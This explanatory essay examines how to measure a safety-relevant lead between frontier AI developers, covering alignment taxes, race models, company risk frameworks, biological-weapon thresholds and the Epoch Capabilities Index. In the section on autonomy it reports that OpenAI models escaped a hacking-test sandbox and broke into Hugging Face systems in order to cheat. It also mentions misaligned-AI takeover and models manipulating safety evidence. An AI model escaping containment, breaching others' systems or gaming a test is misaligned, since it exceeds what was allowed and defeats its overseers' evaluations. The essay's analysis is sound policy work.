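# Which capabilities define a safety-relevant lead in frontier AI

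## What a lead is for and who has to judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems and compete to stay ahead. A lead is the margin by which one developer's systems are ahead of its nearest rival's. It is meaningful only if the capability and the unit of measurement are stated. The capability might be writing software or breaking into computer networks, and the unit might be points on a test or months of progress.

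Besides being worth money, a lead gives a developer time to find out whether its systems are safe, which is why people who study catastrophic risk from AI care about it. By catastrophic risk they mean harms on the scale of a biological attack, or of humans permanently losing control over AI systems. A developer that is ahead can hold back a new model or delay training the next one while it investigates. If a developer with a close rival pauses in the same way, the rival overtakes it and may be less careful.

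LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, defines the alignment tax as what developers give up by building an aligned system (roughly, one that pursues the goals its makers intend) instead of an unaligned one. This can be working time, computing power or performance. The tax could range from zero, where nobody would have a reason to release the unaligned version, to total, where alignment would make the system useless. According to the entry, it is probably somewhere in between. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two responses, which are to find the will to pay the tax or to do research that lowers it.

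Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, splits the tax further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He distinguishes lost performance, development costs such as staff and computing, and the calendar time needed to turn a freshly trained model into an acceptably aligned one. A lead measured in months most directly covers the calendar time, while lost performance reduces a lead measured in points. Spending a lead means giving up some or all of it by delaying capability work or deployment to do safety work.

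### Six months ahead, four months of delay

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, meaning that B's best system will be able to do in six months what A's can do today. A stops for four months and puts its staff and computers on safety work, while B carries on. When A starts again, B is still two months short of the point where A stopped, so A has used four months of its lead for safety work and is still ahead.

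Nobody has measured how much four months of delay improves safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which a lab that gives all its computing power to safety research halves the monthly chance of catastrophe every 2.9 months. At that rate, A's four-month delay would reduce the monthly chance to about 40 percent of its starting level. The final system in the scenario needs nearly six halvings, which would take at least 17.2 months. Gan fitted these numbers to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than to data, so they illustrate the problem more than they resolve it.

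The timing of a delay also matters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it.

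The sum "six minus four" also assumes that B moves at a steady speed, whatever A does. But if B relies mostly on models and methods that leak from A, B slows down when A does, and A loses almost none of its lead by delaying.

Now suppose the six-month lead came from combined results on general benchmarks, which are standard tests of coding, mathematics, scientific knowledge and so on. In automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, B is level with A.

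While A waits, B puts its research systems to work. If they make B 1.5 times as fast as the pace used to estimate the six-month gap, B closes the gap in four months, on the day A restarts. If they double B's speed, B passes A after three months, while A is still doing its safety work. A stays ahead only if the speed-up is smaller than 1.5 times. The six-month estimate was based on B's past pace, but B already matches A in the capability that determines how fast it will progress from here.

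A second problem, which faster measurement wouldn't fix, is that automated AI research may itself be one of the dangerous capabilities. Amodei fears that, left unchecked, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. A safety-relevant lead gives its holder time or means to reduce catastrophic risk before a rival reaches the same dangerous capability. B can already automate AI research, so A can hold its own system back for four months without making B's any less dangerous.

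A's delay might still do some good, because A could publish what it learns and B could use it. A 2026 summary of research notes by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, describes an extreme version called "self immolation", in which the leader stops, accepts that others will overtake it and gives its safety methods to whoever does. According to the notes, competitors are unlikely to apply those methods well, and a chief executive is even less likely to agree to the plan. The choice is still coherent, but it is very different from a delay that A can take without being overtaken, and A's board should know which one it is voting for.

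### Scores, profiles, margins and thresholds

The two versions of the story differ in what A counted. A general capability score combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. A capability profile gives a developer's standing in each domain separately. A is six months ahead on a general score, but a profile shows that it has this lead in most domains and is only level in AI research.

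Scores are easy to compare, since anyone can subtract one from another and there is always a winner. With a profile, two developers can each be ahead in something, with no rule for saying who leads overall. But averaging removes the one fact that changed the meaning of A's delay. In the reverse case, a developer that is level on general tests and well ahead in automated AI research has a lead that doesn't show in the score.

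A lead can also be either a margin between two developers' scores or one developer's position as the only one past a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger precautions. Suppose the threshold on a test of hacking ability is 60 points. If developer A scores 61 and developer B scores 58, the margin is small, but only A has the dangerous capability, and A can work on it before B reaches the threshold. If A scores 90 and B scores 65, the margin is large, but both are past the threshold, so A can no longer keep the capability out of the world by holding back. If A scores 50 and B scores 30, neither has reached the threshold, and A may do better to save its lead for later.

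It also matters whether a lead shrinks or grows if left alone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports 4,000 simulations of two blocs competing in AI capability, deployment and computing infrastructure. When the income gap had reached a factor of five, holding back the leader's progress and capacity to scale prevented runaway dominance in over 90 percent of the cases driven by accumulated infrastructure and deployment, but in only 12 percent of those where better AI sped up AI progress. The simulations model income, not safety, so they can't show how long A may safely wait. They do suggest that a gap in self-accelerating research differs in kind from a gap in data centres, even if both start out the same size.

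### The race with one number

Much of the theory goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford that models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a single number *c* for its capability and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works, from not at all when *e* is 0 to as much as it minds a disaster when *e* is 1.

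If everyone knows everyone's capability, the safety level the top team can choose without being undercut depends on Δ, its margin over the second team. When the top team chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the top team can choose safety up to that level, with a maximum of 1. With *e* at 0.5, a margin of 0.3 allows safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. A margin of 0.1 allows safety of only 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

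Armstrong and colleagues define *c* as "AI-building capability", meaning a team's ability to build the next system, not its current system's test results. That seems closer to automated AI research than to a general score. Using a benchmark margin as Δ therefore adds an assumption that isn't in the model. If A believes it leads by 0.3 but the true margin is zero, B can win by being slightly less careful than A. A can then do the same to B, and the model reaches equilibrium only when both have given up on safety entirely.

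The report also implies that measuring leads can make the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a one-half chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and a two-thirds chance if both teams know both capabilities.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, take closer to the opposite view. Their two firms choose a speed at every moment, not just once at the start, while a safety threshold rises steadily. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above that threshold. In one equilibrium, the firm behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. This is among the most exact descriptions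 in the literature of how a firm might use up a lead. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and in a middle range both racing and restraint can occur. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before the other responds.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because visibility is more useful to firms that can still react. The 2026 model looks like the better guide for real developers, who release models every few months and watch each other closely. It improves on the 2013 model by combining a margin with a threshold. But it still gives each firm only one capability number, so it can't represent a case where B is behind overall but level in research.

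### Greenblatt's plans

In 2025 Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took a more practical approach and sorted plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe by how much lead time would be available for safety work. AI 2040, a scenario that he and the AI Futures Project team published in 2026, labels plans with a similar set of letters. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists them. Plan A is a slowdown agreed between the United States and China that delays vastly superhuman AI from about 2030, in the authors' baseline, to 2040. Plan B gains time by sabotaging rival projects. Plan C is called "Burn the Lead". Plan D is a plain race, and Plan S shuts development down.

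Plan C is the one that depends on a company being ahead. In the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the plan assumes that the leader is willing to make sacrifices and that competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stands still. By default, the leader keeps developing its systems until they could, with some further work, automate both AI research and technical safety research. Then it pauses, because AI help makes each month of safety work more productive at that point. The pause uses up most of the lead but leaves some margin so that the AI systems that take on the work afterwards can proceed carefully. Even so, according to the notes, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

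The plan measures the lead in months until someone overtakes the leader, but uses a particular set of AI abilities to decide when to use that lead. According to the notes, these two measures can diverge. If AI systems turn out to be poor at the conceptual side of safety research, the leader will reach the pausing point late, when its AI research is already moving extremely fast. A rival with similar research systems would be moving just as fast, so a lead that looked like nine months at last year's pace could last only a few weeks.

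### Who has to judge

A developer deciding whether to delay knows the capabilities of the models it uses internally but has not released, and can only guess at those of its rival's unreleased models. It also has a stake in whether it is judged to be ahead, especially if it has promised to delay only when it is in the lead, as Anthropic has. It may also be measuring its lead in customers and sales rather than dangerous capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its "commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but a company could give up a lot of business without slowing its research.

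An outside evaluator has less of a stake in the result than the company does, but until recently also had less access. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give third-party evaluators, such as the AI-testing non-profit METR, roughly the access an employee has. By November 2026, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators on these terms. This helps with only half of the problem, because judging a lead requires comparing two companies, and an evaluator with inside access only to company A still sees only company B's public releases.

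Governments also worry about different rivals than companies do. A company's nearest competitor may be across town, under the same laws, and a regulator can slow both companies at once. The regulator worries about the competitor abroad. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress halted. These figures needn't contradict each other, because a slower rival takes longer to make the same progress. But a regulator who confuses them will misjudge by months how long a delay the lead permits. The regulator must also set its rule before anyone knows how productive safety research will be.

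All three must do the same job in the same order. They have to choose the capabilities that count before looking at the results, or they will end up choosing whatever is easy to test or favours the answer they want. Then they measure both developers on those capabilities and decide what to do when the results are uneven, as they were for A and B. Only after that can they write a rule for deciding who is ahead, by how much, and how long a delay that lead allows.

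## Choosing the capabilities that count

The purpose of a safety-relevant lead suggests three questions to ask about any capability that might go on the list:

- Danger: If a rival reached this level first, would that cause a catastrophe or permit one?
- Speed: Does the capability change how fast the gap between developers grows or shrinks?
- Safety work: Does it let the leader do more safety work in the time available?

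A capability belongs on the list if it clearly meets any one criterion, but each criterion affects the decision differently. A dangerous capability has a threshold to watch for. If a capability changes how fast the gap widens or narrows, past trends are a poor guide to how long the lead will last, as with A and B. A capability that helps with safety work makes each month of delay more valuable.

Many impressive skills are harmless, so identifying the dangerous ones requires a standard. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. An AI system can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the centrifuges, so a lone amateur is hardly any closer to a bomb. A state that already has centrifuges might gain more from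 the same explanation.

The table applies the three questions to six candidate capabilities. The answers are judgements, not measurements. Autonomy here means the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, and persuasion means the ability to change what people believe or do.

| Capability | Danger if a rival is first | Effect on the speed of the gap | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
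| Automated AI research | High. The rival could soon reach the other dangerous capabilities too. | Large. It speeds up whoever has it. | Large, if the same systems can also do safety research. |
| Cyber | High. Attackers could use the rival's model to break into critical systems. | Moderate. A thief who copies the leader's model closes the gap at once. | Moderate. The leader can find and fix its own security flaws. |
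| Autonomy | High if the system is misaligned, because it could do harm without anyone directing it. | Moderate, mostly through AI research. | Mixed. AI systems can run more experiments, but people can check less of the work. |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | High, but just as high if the leader is first. | Very small. | Small. Some of the same knowledge helps with vaccines and detection. |
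| Persuasion | Uncertain. Influence also requires an audience. | Small. | Possibly negative. A persuasive system could mislead the people testing it. |
| Safety research | Low. A rival with this ability can make its own systems safer. | Small, though a lower alignment tax lets the leader keep more of its lead. | Large, by definition. |

Automated AI research is the only candidate that scores highly on all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, explains that this capability by itself could speed up progress until every other threat on Anthropic's list develops very quickly. It is also the only capability Anthropic uses to decide when its promise to delay while in the lead applies.

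Another reason Anthropic gives for concentrating on AI research is that it is easier to assess than energy, robotics or weapons development. That is a sensible reason to test it first, but it doesn't show that the other fields matter less. A judge who leaves them out should record them as unmeasured.

Cyber capability matters because it is dangerous in itself and because it can change the gap between developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Astra model as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A rival could use such skills to steal a model instead of catching up with it, but the leader could also use them to protect its lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues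 in its own systems, a number that Amodei considers typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry.

Autonomy is hard to separate from cyber skill. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. They needed cyber skill to get out and autonomy to carry on without instructions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 safety rules, notes that cyber was the only category in those rules that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A judge should still test the two separately, because a system can be good at hiding what it does without being a great hacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models pose limited risk, and its first claim is that they are unlikely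 to have strong covert capabilities.

The case for counting persuasion is weaker. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) ranks damage to the integrity of information among the most pressing harms from AI today, but a present harm isn't necessarily a route to catastrophe. CSIS notes that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. The better reason to measure persuasion is its effect on safety work. Anthropic expects that AI systems advanced enough to automate research may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and may be good at manipulating it. If so, four months of testing could make the leader more confident in its systems without making them safer.

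Safety research is on the list because two developers with the same six-month lead can get very different amounts of safety from it, depending on how good their safety research is. Unlike a lead in the other capabilities, a lead in safety research isn't dangerous to lose, and A would be glad if B caught up.

### Biological weapons

Help with biological weapons is the hardest case, because a system that can provide it is dangerous even if no other developer has one. Anthropic sets two thresholds. The lower one covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one covers systems that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with consequences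 on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

A lead in this capability therefore seems to bring no benefit. An attacker needs only one model that will help. If only A has passed the threshold, A's model is the only one worth attacking, so A's lead is itself the source of the danger. Being ahead doesn't make that model safer, and A would be no worse off if it were behind. Skill in biology also does little to speed up AI research. So A should protect its model equally well whether it is first or fifth to reach the threshold.

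This argument is right about how A should treat its own model. Anthropic's policy is consistent with it, since the company plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. But the argument leaves out the period when A knows about the danger and less careful developers do not have a comparable model.

Suppose A discovers in January that one of its unreleased models is past the lower threshold. B reaches the same point in April, with safeguards as good as A's. In October, a third developer releases a similar model as a free download, with safeguards that users can remove. A's lead over B was only three months, but nine months passed between A's discovery and the release of a model that anyone could misuse. For biological weapons, the lead that counts is the one over the first developer with weaker safeguards, who may not be the nearest rival.

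A can keep the model unreleased during those months, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra when, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A can also tell governments which steps towards a weapon have become easier, so that they know what to look for. At its higher threshold, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. Companies that make DNA to order can tighten their checks on customers, and researchers can start developing vaccines.

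Whether nine months is long enough depends on the defence. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, about seven and a half months later. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A project that long would outlast a typical lead over an American rival, but it might fit within the lead over a Chinese one.

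Public defences can take much longer. The US government has a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which an attacker might need to turn a digital design into a real organism. An update was due in August 2025, and CSIS found it still unfinished a year later. Even if a company gives a government nine months' warning, a new defence may not be ready by the end of that period.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, because different tests produce different results. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the AI group would have. But a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on whether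 they completed a series of steps. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out an effect from current ones.

Experts may gain more than novices. In August 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The team had expert staff, specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory, so the result is little evidence of what a novice could do. It is more relevant to Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns well-funded teams.

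The warning is meant to give defenders time, so A should probably act on the written plans without waiting for a laboratory trial to confirm them. A could then track the other developers with less effort by checking whether their public models now score as high on biology benchmarks as its own model did in January. This adapts a test described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, in which a developer checks whether its new model consistently scores lower on those benchmarks than an older one that it judged safe enough to release.

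The reply therefore succeeds, but only for a lead that A already has. It gives A no reason to train a model to be better at biology just to stay ahead, since that would create the danger sooner. An assessment of who is ahead should report help with biological weapons as a threshold, a date and an estimate of the warning time, without counting it towards anyone's lead.

### Existing lists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave an early list of six skills that would be strategically useful to a very capable AI system: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system good enough at improving itself could use that skill to acquire the others, which is close to Anthropic's reason for watching automated AI research. Bostrom included economic productivity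 because wealth can buy influence and computing hardware. A commercial lead therefore does have some bearing on safety, since a company that earns more can buy more computing power, but the effect is slow and indirect.

AI companies' own lists are shorter and focus on harm. Besides its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic has one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and "instrumental reasoning", meaning reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. Microsoft's February 2025 framework covers weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.

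| Capability | Bostrom | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under autonomy |
| Cyber | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Partly, as strategizing | Under misaligned systems | For research only | Partly, as instrumental reasoning | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Under technology research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
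| Persuasion | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Safety research | No | No | No | No | No |

All five lists include automated AI research and weapons in some form. They differ on cyber and persuasion, which is enough to change who is ahead. If developer A is better at automated research and developer B is better at hacking, A can truthfully claim to lead on Anthropic's list and B can truthfully claim to lead on OpenAI's. None of the lists includes safety research, because they are lists of dangers. A developer that uses one of them to judge a lead will therefore leave out the ability that determines how useful its extra time is.

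Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, but the company dropped it in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 version tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. At least two of these criteria would be hard for slow political influence to meet. In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in a separate document on how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

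OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable makes sense for a safety policy, since a company can't enforce a threshold it can't test. But using the same requirement to judge a lead would exclude capabilities that are dangerous but hard to measure. It is safer to keep those capabilities on the list and say that nobody knows who is ahead on them.

### Which developers count as rivals

A lead also depends on which other developers A compares itself with. These are usually other frontier developers, but organisations define the frontier differently. The Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, so a model with unremarkable general results could qualify by being unusually good at hacking.

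In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use general benchmarks alone to define frontier AI. The term covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of these benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly overall. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular areas of risk, and meeting any one of these would qualify a system as frontier AI.

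The model used in the virus-design work was trained on genetic sequences and would do badly at coding or history questions, so it falls outside the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It also falls outside the Forum's definition, which refers to high-risk tests but covers only general-purpose models. The World Internet Conference's definition could cover it, because it includes models at the frontier of specialised domains.

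Any of these definitions may be adequate for a general judgement about the AI industry. To assess a safety-relevant lead, A should identify its nearest rival separately for each capability. The nearest rival in automated AI research will almost certainly be another large developer, while in biology it might be a university laboratory with a specialised model and no safety policy.

Definitions based on a 12-month comparison have another weakness. If general scores stopped rising, no new model would outperform a year-old one, and the Forum's definition would soon stop covering any models, even though they would be as dangerous as before.

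### The case for counting general performance

A list of dangers can include only those its writers have thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyber attacks. The study graded only the written policies, so some companies may search for unknown risks more than they have promised to. Still, a developer could be well ahead in an ability that is on no list and turns out to be dangerous.

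Lists also go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger protections. It added a weapons threshold for state programmes in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and had revised two of the new thresholds by July. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was replacing its framework as well. A board that measured a lead against the list of early 2024 would have left out automated AI research, which now looks like the most important item.

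General performance is a natural way to cover these gaps, since a model that gets better at most things has probably got better at some dangerous thing that nobody is testing. Microsoft's framework treats general reasoning, mathematics, long-context work, software engineering and similar abilities as early signs of dangerous ones. If a model does well enough on them, Microsoft tests it in depth for the specific dangers. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 fits this pattern. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that tests over a few days found large advances in both Astra's coding and its hacking.

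But a lead in general performance isn't much use for safety. A can't tell from a six-month general lead which danger to work on, or whether B already has it. As CSIS emphasises, models don't become dangerous at the same rate in every field as they become more intelligent. General measures can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the computing power for the first stage of training a language model, which early regulations used to decide which models to cover. This measure became less informative when developers began to get more of their improvement from later training and from giving models more computing power while they work on a problem.

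A general score is most useful as an alarm. If B's score jumps, A should retest B's public models on every capability on the list and look for new capabilities to add. When A finds one, it should record the date it was added and measure both developers on it before deciding who leads. The alarm is more reliable the more closely scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

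## Testing whether a general capability score is enough

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a good way to check how closely different abilities improve together, because Epoch AI publishes the code and anyone can rerun it with different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

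### How the index works

No benchmark is useful for every model. One that was hard for GPT-4 in 2023 may be trivial for a model from 2026, and few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. With so many gaps, a plain average would favour models tested mostly on easy benchmarks.

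The method therefore estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. An S-shaped curve links them:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here exp is the exponential function. Since exp(0) is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and one 10 points below it 27 percent. With a slope of 0.3, the model 10 points above should score 95 percent. A steep benchmark therefore separates models well, but only within a narrow range of capability, because the curve is almost flat near 0 and 100 percent.

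In Epoch AI's data, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78 percent on a mock mathematics contest and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Since the model has the same capability score on both tests, FrontierMath must have the higher difficulty. GPT-5 nano, with a lower ECI of about 139, scored 8 percent on FrontierMath.

To find the numbers, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. It then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Models that have been scored on several tests put those tests on a common scale. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, which helps place models that have been scored on only one of the two.

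The data can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are informative.

The current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. A model needs at least four results to get a score. Anthropic also computes its own version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Few results connect the two scales, so subtracting one score from the other would be a mistake.

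### From points to months

In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 165. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out. At that pace, the two-point gap is about 1.7 months of progress.

That figure has a wide margin of error. Claude Fable 5, the June 2026 model that topped the index before Astra, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent range from 159.3 to 165.8. If the two September leaders had equally wide ranges and independent errors, there would be about a three-in-four chance that Astra was ahead, and the 90 percent range for its lead would run from two months behind to five and a half months ahead. In practice, some errors affect both models in the same way, which would narrow the range somewhat.

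Scores also change after they are published, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In its early September data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 3.1 points, or about 2.6 months, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. By mid-November, the gap was about one point, or less than a month, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Both models were a year old by then, yet the revision was as large as Astra's entire lead.

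By mid-November the best score on the index was 173, six points higher than Astra's in September. At 14 points a year, the best score would have risen by less than three points in those ten weeks. Refitting the index may explain part of the jump. But if the frontier has sped up, each point represents less time, and at 28 points a year a two-point lead is less than a month. Epoch AI finds that the pace has changed before, rising by 90 percent in April 2024. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a two-point lead would be four months.

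A judge can measure a past lead without assuming a pace of progress by checking when a rival reached the leader's score. In the Epoch AI data, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 when it came out in April 2025. xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July, and Gemini 3 Pro became the first model from another company to beat o3 in November. So o3 was three months ahead if Grok 4 counts as having caught up, and seven months ahead if it doesn't. The choice between those two figures depends on a difference of less than 0.2 points, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

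A deeper objection is that points don't represent a fixed amount of anything. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps. Dividing by the recent pace helps when two models are close together, because it measures only how long the frontier took to cover a similar stretch, but it helps less when one model is far behind.

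Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, instead had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on its Intelligence Index. On this evidence, anyone comparing the two models' general capability in September should have called it a tie.

Large general leads are also rare. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, while the second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A developer can stay ahead for longer by releasing one leading model after another. Still, developer A's six-month lead over B would be unusually large today.

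### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank in coding is therefore quite a good guide to its rank in mathematics.

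But this probably overstates how much we can learn about a lead from a general score. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any comparison that spans many years will produce high correlations. Height and reading ability, for example, are closely related across schoolchildren of all ages but hardly related among ten-year-olds. Some of the benchmark data runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, whereas judging a lead usually means comparing two models released a few months apart.

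The same problem affects some of the best evidence for the index. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining tests clearly helps, but both the scores and the time horizons rise with a model's release date, so the result is weaker evidence about models of the same age.

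Researchers use principal component analysis to find out how many separate abilities lie behind the scores. It finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next-best combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and of similar size, as one would expect from a general ability. A second component, barely distinguishable from chance, contrasted office and computer-use tasks with vision and advanced mathematics. It mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were consistent with noise.

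The general factor leaves half the variance unexplained, so there is a lot of room for one developer to be ahead in something important. Some of that half is surely noise, but the analysis can't show that all of it is. A component stands out only when it affects scores on several tests, and the list of 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues includes just one dedicated hacking test, Cybench. If two models differed greatly but only in hacking, the difference would appear in a single column of the data and look like noise. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing results from those of similar models, which probably made the models look more alike than they are.

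A direct check on the index gives a somewhat better result. The one-number predictions of Ho and colleagues explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. On average, 19 to 29 percent of the variation on these benchmarks remains unexplained, and the figures exclude benchmarks with fewer results.

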